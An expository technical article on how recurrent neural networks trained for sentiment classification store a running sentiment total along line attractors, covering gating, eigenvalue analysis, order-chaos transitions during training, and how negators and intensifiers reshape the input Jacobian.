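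In a real network, unlike in this table, neutral words have small effects that may not cancel out, the readout combines several modes, and the linear rule is only approximate, with an error of around 10% in each step. Adding up the words' effects also gives "not great" almost the same score as "great", so the line alone cannot explain how a network handles negation.

### One mechanism in twelve networks

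Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the analysis for all twelve networks and reported nearly the same arrangement each time. The slow points formed a line, the slowest left eigenvector separated positive from negative words, and the matching right eigenvector pointed along the line. They called this a "surprising near-universality" and suggested that line attractors might also appear in networks trained on other tasks that require collecting evidence over a long sequence.

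The agreement is notable because the architectures retain information in different ways, and their equations do not require them to develop the same kind of memory. However, the datasets differ in how strongly they test that memory. At the end of a 20-word sentence, even a mode with a time constant of 100 tokens retains 82% of the first word's contribution. A network trained on the Stanford sentences could therefore classify them well without a mode that lasts 1,000 tokens, so a line attractor in that network is weaker evidence of long memory than one in a network that reads whole reviews.

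The clearest exception is the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp. The main text mentions "another solution" for the vanilla architecture, and a caption in the supplement notes that this network's hidden states show an unstable oscillation. In the linear approximation, such a state spirals outwards. Because tanh units stay between −1 and 1, the spiral must eventually stop growing, and the state may then go round in a loop. The network could still keep a running total in a direction outside the plane of the loop, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not work out whether it does. It classified 92.96% of test reviews correctly, only 0.4 percentage points below the bag-of-words model.

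Unlike the gated networks, vanilla RNNs scored below the bag-of-words model on all three datasets in 2019. In 2020, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that shuffling the words of a review lowered the accuracy of the gated networks but not of the vanilla RNN. A line attractor may therefore be most of what a vanilla network learns from sentiment labels, but only part of what a gated network learns. Aitken and colleagues, who found that the line is the two-class case of a wider family of shapes, studied only the three gated architectures. The case for universality is therefore stronger among gated networks than across all four types.

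### The easy-task objection

The accuracy figures in this table suggest a less interesting reason for the agreement. The first three rows are from Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), and the last row, for IMDB, is from Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020). All figures are percentages of test examples.

| Dataset | Bag of words | Vanilla RNN | Update-gate RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
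| Yelp, 2019 | 93.37 | 92.96 | 95.67 | 95.84 | 95.05 |
| IMDB, 2019 | 88.53 | 87.08 | 87.96 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| Stanford, 2019 | 79.74 | 78.09 | 77.74 | 80.25 | 80.09 |
| IMDB, 2020 | 89.47 | 89.55 | 89.43 | 89.63 | 91.59 |

In the 2019 results from Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the bag-of-words model, which adds up word weights, beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB. It also beat two of the four on the Stanford sentences, where the GRU led it by half a point, or about five sentences in a thousand. Only five of the twelve networks did better than the bag-of-words model. A linear model trained directly on the task scored only around 3% below the LSTM.

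If adding up the sentiment of individual words is nearly the best possible method on a dataset, any network that trains successfully will probably learn to do it. The fact that four architectures all form a line attractor on IMDB may therefore reflect the film reviews more than the nature of recurrent networks. The same agreement would be much stronger evidence about recurrent networks on a task where adding up words fails, because the networks could then have learned any of several plausible solutions.

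The Yelp results partly answer this objection. The three gated networks beat the bag-of-words model there by 1.7 to 2.5 points and still have line attractors, so networks evidently form the line even when they have learned more than counting. But the line does not explain the extra points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged this and guessed that an unknown mechanism for phrases such as "not bad" might be responsible. As of 2019, then, the architectures were known to share only the part of the solution that a bag-of-words model also has.

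The 2020 figures also weaken the objection. The new LSTM reached 91.59% accuracy on IMDB, 2.1 points above the bag-of-words model and 4.7 points above the previous year's LSTM. IMDB reviews therefore contain useful information beyond word counts, which the 2019 networks had failed to use. The other three architectures still finished within 0.2 points of the bag-of-words model. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo analyzed in detail a GRU trained on Yelp, and we can't infer what the new IMDB LSTM's slow points look like from its accuracy alone.

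The objection also leaves open how a recurrent network has to store a running total. The success of a bag-of-words model shows only that such a total is enough for the task. That model has access to the whole document at once and needs no memory, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve its total through well over a hundred updates. Researchers can only find out whether all networks do this in the same way by training many of them.

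### How far trained networks agree

In the same year, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience for *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They combined the same four architectures with two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights), and trained each combination from 30 random starting points. None of the tasks involved language, but one resembles sentiment classification. In that task, the network received two streams of random numbers and a constant cue that selected one of them, and it had to report the running total of the selected stream over 30 steps.

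On the running-total task, all the architectures formed approximate line attractors. Vanilla RNNs kept the total in a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several modes. The LSTM trained on Yelp is similar to the gated networks, since it has two 100-token modes besides its slowest one, and these also last long enough to be useful. The vanilla RNN trained on Yelp fits this pattern less well, since there was no sign of an oscillating alternative on the running-total task.

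The shape of the hidden states varied widely between architectures and activation functions. One common measure of similarity is how well a linear map can match one network's states to another's. By this measure, trained and untrained networks with the same activation function could resemble each other more than two trained networks with different ones. Similar hidden states therefore do not prove that two networks perform the same computation, and networks whose states look different may still perform the same one. So a claim about a common mechanism has to rest on slow points and eigenvectors, as it does in the sentiment study.

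On the task of storing three binary values, the comparison excluded the networks most likely to have learned a different solution. The procedure could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those that deviated from the most common number, which made up less than 10% of the population. On the running-total task, the arrangement of slow points along the line depended on the activation function, though not much on the architecture.

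The sentiment study analysed only one network per combination, and that network may not be typical. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) presents several tasks on which networks with identical hyperparameters reach qualitatively different solutions. Choosing the best network by validation accuracy could also favour one type of solution. We know that a good GRU trained on IMDB has a line attractor, but we don't know what share of GRUs trained the same way have one.

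Later results on task difficulty make the easy-task objection harder to assess. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed 3,400 vanilla RNNs on four tasks, again none involving language. They made the tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, and in one task also by lengthening a delay or requiring a second answer. As the tasks became harder, the dynamics of independently trained networks became more alike, although their weights differed more. The objection rests on roughly the opposite assumption, that networks agree mainly on easy tasks.

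The two ideas are compatible if we distinguish how hard a task's rule is from how much memory the task requires. Sentiment classification has an easy rule, since adding up word weights gets most reviews right, but it requires a long memory. In one of their tasks, Huang and colleagues trained networks to compare two pulses separated by a delay, and lengthening the delay alone made the dynamics more similar across networks. When the networks also had to output the size of the difference as well as its sign, additional line attractors appeared. Sentiment classifiers might therefore develop a line more because reviews are long than because the labels are simple. One could test this by training networks on reviews cut to different lengths and checking whether the short ones produce a wider range of solutions.

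Standard training tends to produce line attractors on memory tasks, but networks can also solve these tasks without them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each new network if a linear map can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. These networks solved a set of classic neuroscience tasks without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. They tended to keep information in patterns of activity that changed over time, and they did better than ordinary networks in some difficult tests outside the training conditions.

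Standard training of a text classifier might tend to produce a line attractor because reviews vary in length and the same readout has to work on every final state. A line attractor keeps the total along the same direction throughout the review, so the readout can be a single fixed vector. If the pattern that stores the total kept changing, the readout would have to recover the total from whichever pattern was present at the last word. This convenience does not rule out other solutions.

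### Tests since 2021

Much of the later literature uses the line attractor as a starting point. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) study networks that work out what a user wants from a short request, and both cite the line in sentiment classifiers as a known result. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* cites the earlier work for the claim that several architectures behave qualitatively alike on integration tasks. These citations show that other researchers find the result useful, but they add no new evidence about sentiment classifiers.

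Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) came closest to a replication in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*. They trained 20 networks on IMDB, ten with all the available training data and ten with half of it. They then trained one larger GRU, the meta-model, to imitate all 20. Along with each word, the meta-model receives a short vector that specifies which network to imitate. They trained it to match that network's output after every word and to have hidden states from which a learned map can reconstruct that network's hidden states.

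Cotler and colleagues searched the meta-model for slow points at several settings of this vector and found a line attractor each time. The lines had very similar shapes for settings within the same group of ten. Across groups, the lines ranged from short and thick at settings corresponding to networks trained on half the data to long and thin at settings corresponding to networks trained on all of it, with intermediate shapes at intermediate settings. In a separate test, they started the meta-model from a slow point with a neutral score and fed it single words from a list of 14 positive, 12 negative and 18 neutral words. It tended to score these words more sensibly at settings closer to the one that classified reviews best, though the trend was noisy.

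This extends the evidence from one network per combination to a small population, with some reservations. The two studies share an author, David Sussillo, so they are not independent, and the second returns to IMDB, the dataset on which the easy-task objection is strongest. More importantly, the slow points belong to the meta-model. A GRU that has to reproduce a running sentiment score after every word might form a line attractor even if the networks it imitates have none. The systematic difference between the two groups of lines suggests that the meta-model captured something about the originals, but only a search for slow points in each of the 20 networks would show whether they have line attractors themselves.

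## How gates and training produce slow modes

The 1,000-token mode of the sentiment LSTM depends on an eigenvalue of about 0.999. At 0.99, the memory would last about 100 tokens, and at 0.9, only 9.5. At 1.008, the mode would grow by a factor of $e$ every 125 tokens instead of decaying.

In a vanilla network, the recurrent weights set the eigenvalues almost directly. A single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1})$ has the eigenvalue $w$ at $h = 0$, so a 1,000-token memory requires $w$ to be within about 0.001 of 1. Training can find weights this precise without gates, as it does in vanilla RNNs trained to keep a running total, but gates make the range of weights that produce slow modes much wider.

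### How a gate brings the eigenvalue close to 1

In the rule for one unit of an update-gate RNN, $h_t = g\,h_{t-1} + (1-g)\,c$, both the gate $g$ and the candidate state $c$ can depend on the old state. Differentiating with respect to $h_{t-1}$ gives

$$\lambda = g + (1-g)\,s + (h_{t-1} - c)\,\frac{dg}{dh_{t-1}}, \qquad s = \frac{dc}{dh_{t-1}}.$$

At a fixed point the old state equals the candidate, so the last term vanishes and the rest rearranges to

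$$1 - \lambda = (1-g)(1-s).$$

If the candidate does not depend on the past state, $s = 0$ and the eigenvalue is $g$. Otherwise the gate multiplies the distance between $s$ and 1 by $1-g$. With $s = 0.9$ and no gate, the time constant is 9.5 tokens. A gate of 0.99 raises the eigenvalue to 0.999 and the time constant to about 1,000 tokens. With the same gate and $s = 0.8$, the time constant would be about 500 tokens. The gate also slows growth. With $s = 1.5$, activity grows by a factor of $e$ in 2.5 tokens without a gate and in 200 tokens with a gate of 0.99.

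The gate now has to be close to 1, but this takes less precise tuning than setting $w$ directly, because a gate is a sigmoid, $g = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the state and the input. When $s = 0$, the time constant is roughly $e^u$, so lowering $u$ from 6.9 to 6.8 shortens it from 993 tokens to 898. Lowering $w$ by the same 0.1 in the tanh unit, from 0.999 to 0.899, would shorten its memory from 1,000 tokens to 9.4.

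A gate near 1 also makes it harder to store anything new. At $g = 0.999$, only a thousandth of the candidate enters the state. A word can have a larger effect by lowering the gate, but in a GRU or an update-gate RNN, lowering it to 0.9 admits a tenth of the candidate and also erases a tenth of the old value. An LSTM has separate forget and input gates, so its cell can keep nearly all of the old value and still add a large amount.

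### Slow modes in untrained networks

In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) work out what gates do in large networks with random weights, as they are before training. They draw the weights from normal distributions, let the number of units go to infinity and leave out any input that varies over time. In this limit, the combined influence of all the other units on any one unit behaves like a random signal with known statistics, and one can calculate where the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie.

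In an untrained GRU at the zero state, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian fill a disc in the complex plane with centre $z$ and radius $(1-z)\,r\,a_h$, where $z$ and $r$ are the values of the update and reset gates and $a_h$ is the strength of the recurrent weights that feed the candidate. This is the one-unit formula with a disc of values in place of the single slope $s$. If $z = 0.99$, $r = 0.5$ and $a_h = 1$, every eigenvalue has an absolute value between 0.985 and 0.995, so all the time constants lie between 66 and 200 tokens.

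Away from the zero state, the strength of the recurrent weights feeding the update gate also matters. Strong weights push each gate close to 0 or 1. A unit whose gate is at 1 copies its old value and so contributes an eigenvalue of 1. In the limit of infinitely strong weights and no bias, half the units do this, regardless of network size. Can and colleagues show that the forget gate has a similar effect in an LSTM.

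In these random GRUs, all the fixed points other than zero are unstable. But as the update gate's weights grow, the largest eigenvalue at many of these points approaches 1 exponentially fast. These points become marginally stable, meaning small disturbances neither grow nor die out noticeably, as a line attractor requires along its length.

The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly control the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. Stronger weights in these gates increase it. In a GRU without biases, zero is the only fixed point if $a_h$ is below $\sqrt{2}$. If $a_h$ is between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, strong reset-gate weights create many unstable fixed points while zero remains stable. Above 2, zero is also unstable and the network is chaotic. Its state stays within bounds, but tiny differences between two states grow until the states have little in common.

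*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) extended the analysis to a continuous-time model, where a slow mode has an eigenvalue near 0 instead of 1. With perfectly switch-like update gates, no biases and a constant output gate, the network is marginally stable for every recurrent strength between 2 and about 6.2. Earlier models typically needed fine-tuning or special symmetries to be marginally stable.

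With realistic gates, the memory is only approximate. In one simulation, an input lasted ten times a unit's own time constant. When the input pointed along a slow mode, the network retained a trace of it long after it stopped, and stronger inputs left larger traces. An input not aligned with the slow modes faded quickly. The remaining instability eventually destroys the stored trace as well.

According to the continuous-time theory, a constant input can push a stable gated network into chaos if the network is near one of the transitions to chaos, whereas input tends to make a random network without gates less chaotic. Stability without input therefore doesn't guarantee that a gated network is stable while it processes text.

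Both theories explain why slow modes are easy to obtain, but they describe random networks rather than trained ones. In a random network, strong gates produce a number of slow modes proportional to the network's size, while the sentiment LSTM has only a few. Nothing about random weights makes "great" and "awful" push the state in opposite directions along a slow mode, or makes the readout point along it. Can and colleagues did train some GRUs to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels presented one at a time. Networks that started with stronger update-gate weights learned faster and reached higher accuracy within 15 passes through the data. The researchers describe these results as very preliminary, and the task did not involve language.

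### Small weight changes with large effects

Training can create a slow mode while barely altering most of the network. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, split the trained recurrent weights into the random initial matrix and the change that training made:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W.$$

They then asked what rank the change needs, that is, how many independent directions. A rank-one change has the form $uv^{\top}$, so it adds a vector along $u$ in proportion to the state's component along $v$. For three memory and decision tasks from neuroscience, they replaced $\Delta W$ with its best approximation of a given rank and kept $W_0$ unchanged. On average, a rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the error below 5% of its initial value.

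Schuessler and colleagues also tried this on a two-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. A rank-10 approximation of the weight changes recovered the network's final accuracy. When they approximated the whole weight matrices, including the random part, they needed more than half of the full rank to get close. The network therefore relies on its random weights, even though training hardly changed them. In the neuroscience tasks, shuffling the entries of $W_0$ while keeping $\Delta W$ usually ruined performance, because the learned changes depend on the particular initial weights.

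A linear network, $h_t = Wh_{t-1}$, shows how a small change can have such an effect. Suppose it has 256 units and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.031. Its eigenvalues then lie within about 0.5 of zero, so no memory lasts much longer than 1.4 tokens. Adding $0.99\,uu^{\top}$, where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, creates a single eigenvalue close to 1. The added matrix is only an eighth as large as the random one, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Training would still have to fine-tune the eigenvalue.

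Schuessler and colleagues also derived the order in which such changes appear. They considered a linear network that receives a constant input along a vector $m$ and has to produce a target output $\hat z$, read out along a vector $w$. If the recurrent weights start at zero, the change early in training is proportional to

$$\hat z\, w\, m^{\top}.$$

This matrix carries activity from the input direction to the output direction. In a large network $m$ and $w$ are almost orthogonal, so the matrix's eigenvalues are all close to zero and it does not yet change any time constant. Nonzero eigenvalues appear only in the next term of the expansion, which grows with the square of training time. In this simple case, training therefore connects input to output before it lengthens the memory.

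Whether sentiment classifiers learn in the same order is an open question. The derivation covers only linear networks on a single simple task, and the LSTM experiment shows that ten directions are enough for accuracy but does not show that they create the slow modes. Recomputing the Jacobian's eigenvalues with only those ten directions added to the random weights could test whether they do. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (Pellegrino, 2023) found that, on a motor task, the weights stayed within one fixed low-dimensional subspace throughout learning.

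### Between order and chaos on IMDB

Long enough training can push a sentiment network past the point where disturbances persist and into chaos. In *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 60-unit LSTM on IMDB reviews for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with no penalty on large weights. After each epoch, they ran the network on 500 test reviews, each cut or padded to 500 tokens, and then for another 1,100 steps with zero input. They repeated each run with a little noise added to the hidden state at the end of the review. They classified the network as ordered if the two final states agreed and as chaotic if the states had moved apart.

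The LSTM first became chaotic at epoch 114, when its test loss was lowest and its accuracy was 88.34%. In two other runs, the best epoch also coincided with the first transition, at epochs 120 and 190. Between epochs 500 and 1,000 of the main run, the test loss rose slowly and fell abruptly about eight times. Many of the sharp falls coincided with a sudden return from chaos to order. During one smaller fall, near epoch 650, all three stability measures stayed the same, but there was a change in the network's activity shortly after the review.

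A slow line attractor could resemble chaos in part of this test. With a time constant of 1,000 tokens, a third of the difference between two reviews survives 1,100 steps, so the final states of the 500 reviews would remain spread out. Wei and colleagues also calculated a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows. It is negative for a slow line and positive for chaos, and crossed zero at the transitions. At zero, differences neither grow nor shrink, much like with an eigenvalue of 1. One would therefore expect long memory at the best epoch, but only a search for slow points could show whether the network had a line attractor then.

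Chaos after the review ends does not necessarily harm the classification. At a growth rate of 0.001 per token, for example, an error grows by only 65% over 500 tokens. Accuracy changed much less than the loss, which rose mainly because the network became more confident in its wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the weights keep growing during training and carry the network across repeated transitions, but they call this explanation only plausible. The behaviour also depends on the settings. Ten large networks with a high learning rate each had between 12 and 18 sudden falls in loss, while ten small networks with a low learning rate had none and stayed mostly ordered. *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) reports a similar drift towards chaos in a network without recurrence, which the right amount of regularization held at the boundary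 between order and chaos. The tutorial review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) adds that a fall in loss can accompany a switch between chaotic attractors.

### Why an imperfect line is good enough

Almost any change to the weights destroys an exact line attractor. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other, much like the left and right populations in the model of eye position. With an inhibition strength $a$, the equations are

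$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + [1 - a x_2]_+, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + [1 - a x_1]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. At $a = 1$, every state on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is fixed, and nearby states return to it. At $a = 0.999$, only the midpoint remains fixed and the whole segment drains towards it. At $a = 1.001$, the midpoint repels and the two ends attract. Since training never sets a weight exactly, one could object that real networks do not have line attractors at all.

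Ságodi and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that it matters little over a limited time. In the example, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ changes by about 0.1% per unit of time. After 175 units, it has shrunk by 16% at $a = 0.999$ or grown by up to 19% at $a = 1.001$, so the stored number is still there but slightly distorted.

Their general argument uses Fenichel's persistent manifold theorem, which applies to a bounded, smooth set of fixed points that attracts nearby states from every side at a rate well above zero. After a small enough change to the equations, a set of the same shape remains close to the original. The new set still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it, except perhaps at its edges, but they now drift slowly along it. The theorem covers some cases that the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not, because it permits neutral directions along the attractor.

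The speed of the drift also limits how much the network forgets. After time $t$, the error in the stored value, averaged over the attractor, is at most $t$ times the fastest drift. After a 175-word review, this average stays below 5% of the line's length if the state never drifts by more than about 0.03% of that length per token.

Ságodi and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs to remember an angle, adding noise to the hidden states during training. The trained networks had slow rings, most of which contained a few separate stable points with saddles between them. On one 256-step task, networks with similar errors at the end could have very different errors long afterward, depending on how many stable points their rings had. A text classifier may likewise work well on documents of the length it was trained on and fail on much longer ones.

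The theorem fits the sentiment LSTM less well than these rings, because it requires states to approach the line clearly faster than they drift along it. Two of that network's other modes take about 100 tokens to decay, so a state may not settle fully onto the line within a single review.

A two-class classifier can also tolerate some kinds of drift better than others. If the stored total drifts towards either end of the line, as at $a = 1.001$, the network loses how positive a review was but keeps the verdict. Drift to the midpoint eventually erases the verdict too. In the LSTM that Wei and colleagues trained, nearly all reviews led to the same final state during the first 50 epochs and to one of two states during the next 50. The network may have gone from a single resting point to one for each verdict, although a cycle between two states would look the same in their plot.

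## How negation and emphasis work

The recurrent networks that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained use word order, rather than only keeping a running total of word weights. When the words of each Yelp test review were randomly shuffled, which would not change such a total, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points from 95.84%. The LSTM and the update-gate RNN lost a similar amount.

This loss is larger than the GRU's 2.3-point advantage over the bag-of-words model in the same study, which scored 93.57%. The GRU therefore does worse on shuffled reviews than a model that only counts words, probably because shuffling creates misleading phrases as well as breaking up useful ones. If "not" lands in front of "delicious" by chance, the network negates a word that the reviewer meant as praise. The 4-point loss therefore shows how much the GRU relies on word order, but the 2.3-point advantage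 is a better estimate of how much word order improves its accuracy.

One of the reviewers of the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues had asked what happens in the dynamics when a network reads "not bad". The linear rule around a fixed point can't answer this, because words do not interact in it. But the input Jacobian is itself a function of the hidden state. If "not" moves the state to a place where the input Jacobian is different, "bad" can have a different effect there. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore linearized the network around the state just after a modifier word, $h^{\text{mod}}$, and only with respect to the next word:

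$$h_t \approx F(h^{\text{mod}}, 0) + J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}})\,x_t.$$

### A small artificial language

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first studied this effect in a language simple enough that the right answer was always known. Its valence words have the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, like "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". Its two modifier words act like "extremely", which doubles the value of the next word, and "not", which flips the sign of the next four. Each review was a random sequence of 50 words, except that "extremely" could not directly follow itself and "not" could not appear within four tokens of another "not".

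A GRU learned to output the running total of the modified values after every word. It scored "good" as +1, "extremely good" as +2 and "not the the good" as −1. Like the sentiment classifiers, it had a line attractor, and the valence words moved its state along that line.

Suppose the state is at rest somewhere on the line when the network reads "not bad". The word "not" pushes the state off the line, to a region where the input Jacobian is different. There, "bad" raises the score by 1 instead of lowering it by 1, as it would on the line. The state relaxes back to the line within four steps, but the one-unit increase in the score remains.

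To check that the input Jacobian accounts for the changed effect, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compared the linear estimate $w^{\top}J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}})\,x$, where $w$ is the readout vector, with the full nonlinear update for every valence word. The estimate averaged about 92% of the true change.

We can reproduce the main idea with two variables, a running total $s$ and a deflection $m$:

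$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1})\,v_t, \qquad m_t = \alpha\,m_{t-1} + u_t.$$

Here $v_t$ is the value of the current word, and $u_t$ is −2 for "not", +1 for "extremely" and 0 for everything else. The derivative of the new total with respect to the word's value is $1 + m_{t-1}$, which corresponds to the input Jacobian. It is 1 on the line, where $m = 0$, and 2 after "extremely". After "not" it is −1, so "bad", with a value of −1, adds 1 to the total.

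The number $\alpha$ sets how long a modifier lasts. At $\alpha = 0$ it affects only the next word. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the multipliers for the first five words after "not" are −1, −0.6, −0.28, −0.02 and 0.18. The fading negator therefore reverses the first three words, almost completely cancels the fourth and weakens the fifth. In the artificial language, by contrast, "not" reverses exactly four words at full strength and has no effect on the fifth.

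### The modes behind each modifier

To find out how the trained GRU produced two different durations, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated the eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian at the fixed point closest to the state after each modifier. They then measured the angle between the modifier's deflection, $h^{\text{mod}} - h^*$, and each left eigenvector. A small angle means the modifier strongly excites that mode.

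The deflection for "extremely" was closest to the left eigenvector of mode 99, which decays very fast. This suits a modifier whose effect has to disappear after one word. The deflection for "not" was closest to those of modes 69 and 70, a pair with complex eigenvalues. Their rotation may help the network approximate the four-word window, because a rotating component can stay near full strength for a few steps before it falls, while a single real decaying mode loses the same fraction at every step.

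They also removed individual modes from the network's state after it read a modifier, then gave it the word "bad". Removing mode 99 alone eliminated the effect of "extremely". Removing the pair of modes 69 and 70 eliminated the effect of "not", even when neutral words came between "not" and "bad".

These results show that a GRU can learn the mechanism, but this network got more feedback during training than a sentiment classifier does. It received the correct total after every word, including the words right after a modifier. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews receives one label for the whole review, which doesn't identify "not" as a special word.

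### Finding modifier words in real reviews

For the Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did not choose the modifier words by hand. They started their best network, a GRU, from a point $h^*$ on the line attractor, fed it a single word and calculated how much the input Jacobian had changed:

$$\Delta J_{\text{inp}} = J_{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J_{\text{inp}}(h^*), \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}}).$$

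In their set-up, each word in the vocabulary has its own input component, so each column of the input Jacobian describes one word's immediate effect on the network's state. If a column changes after "not", then "not" has changed that word's effect. To get a single number per candidate word, they took the Frobenius norm of $\Delta J_{\text{inp}}$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

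They did this for the 10,000 most common words. Most changed the Jacobian very little, but a few changed it a lot. They counted words with a norm above 0.1 as modifiers. The cutoff was arbitrary, but they report that the results did not depend much on it.

The list included the expected "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". Some of these make sense in restaurant reviews, where the effect of "stars" should depend on whether "zero" or "five" came before it. "Worst" is also strong evidence of sentiment by itself, so a word can be both a valence word and a modifier word. The norm includes changes in the effect of every word in the vocabulary, however rare or neutral, and changes that never affect the score. A high norm therefore shows that a word changes how the network processes the next word, but not whether it negates, emphasises or does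 something unrelated to sentiment.

The search also tested only one word at a time, so it could not detect modifiers made up of several words, such as "far from", unless one of the words also works alone. It started from the same $h^*$ each time, so it does not show whether "not" has the same effect when the review so far has been very positive as when it has been very negative.

### What a barcode measures

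To find out what a modifier does to sentiment, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated its effect on 200 valence words, the 100 most positive and the 100 most negative according to a bag-of-words classifier. For each valence word $x$, they computed

$$\text{barcode}(x) = w^{\top}\,\Delta J_{\text{inp}}\,x.$$

A modifier's barcode is a list of 200 numbers, one for each word $x$. Each number is the change in $x$'s immediate effect on the score when the modifier comes right before it. As an invented example, if "awful" normally lowers the score by 0.8 but raises it by 0.1 right after "not", its entry in the barcode of "not" is +0.9.

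The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. After "extremely", positive words raised the score more than usual and negative words lowered it more. After "not", positive words raised the score less or lowered it, and the effect of negative words shifted strongly in the positive direction.

A negative word can remain negative even when its entry is positive. If "not" changed the effect of "awful" from −0.8 to −0.2, the entry would be +0.6, but "not awful" could still lower the score. The entry also excludes the modifier's own effect along the readout. Predicting how the network scores a phrase therefore requires both the barcode and the ordinary effects of the two words.

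Even so, the barcode of "not" rules out the possibility that the network handles negation only by adding a fixed negative weight for "not" to the weight of the next word. A classifier that did this would correctly score "not great" below "great", but it would also score "not bad" below "bad". Its barcode for "not" would be zero, because "not" would leave the contributions of other words unchanged.

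Some other classifiers appear to lower the score for a negator even when the words it negates are negative. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a convolutional network, which processes short windows of text, and a one-layer Transformer both captured the negation of positive adjectives but seemed to miss it for negative ones. In the same study, deleting the negator from 65 Stanford Sentiment Treebank phrases that start with "not", "never" or "hardly" raised the score every time, even if the rest of the phrase was negative. A test of negation therefore needs phrases such as "not awful" as well as "not awesome". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used both, and the gated networks adjusted their scores appropriately in each case.

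The barcode also bears on an older question, whether a negator flips a word's sentiment or shifts it by a fixed amount. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), early systems used both rules. If "good" is worth +3 and "excellent" +5, flipping makes "not excellent" (−5) worse than "not good" (−3). A shift of 4 makes "not good" −1 and "not excellent" +1, which is arguably closer to what people mean. Flipping would make each entry in the barcode of "not" −2 times the word's normal value, while a fixed shift would make all the entries the same size. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say their results agree with earlier work that favours an additive effect, although an addition that can differ from word to word is more flexible than a fixed shift.

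An entry in a barcode depends on two words, so it works much like a weight for the pair. *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022) uses a related idea to analyse negation and emphasis in recurrent networks. It treats each hidden state as a weighted combination of components that represent short word sequences.

### Two directions for many modifiers

To see whether modifier words push the state in shared directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo applied PCA to the states that the network reached after each one, keeping the resulting directions orthogonal to the line attractor. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance. The researchers call the space spanned by these components the modifier subspace.

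The 96.2% refers only to variation among states that follow a modifier word, so it does not mean that these two components account for much of the hidden state's movement during a review. It also covers only words that passed the threshold, and words with large deflections influence it most.

Negators and intensifiers lay on opposite sides of the plane, which fits the opposite signs in their barcodes. If the input Jacobian changes roughly in proportion to the deflection, deflecting the state the opposite way has the opposite effect on the next word, as with the values −2 and +1 in the two-variable example. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used this proportionality to build a bilinear model of the network.

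The two components had similar barcodes overall but differed for particular words. The effect of "stars" depended strongly on the first component and hardly at all on the second. In line with this, "zero" and "five" deflected the state only along the first. Activity in the first component also decays faster, so the network could adjust the effect of "stars" without changing the effects of later words for long. The components therefore seem to differ more in how long their effects last than in whether they produce negation or emphasis.

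### How long a modifier lasts

To measure how long the deflections last, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed the GRU a modifier word followed by neutral padding tokens. The state returned to the line within about 5 to 10 steps. The average time constant across modifier words was 2.6 tokens for the first component and 4.3 for the second, with some spread in both. The table shows how much of a deflection remains at these average values. For comparison, the last column uses the 1,000-token mode that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in an LSTM trained on Yelp.

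| Tokens since the modifier | First component, τ = 2.6 | Second component, τ = 4.3 | Sentiment mode, τ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 46% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% | 98.0% |

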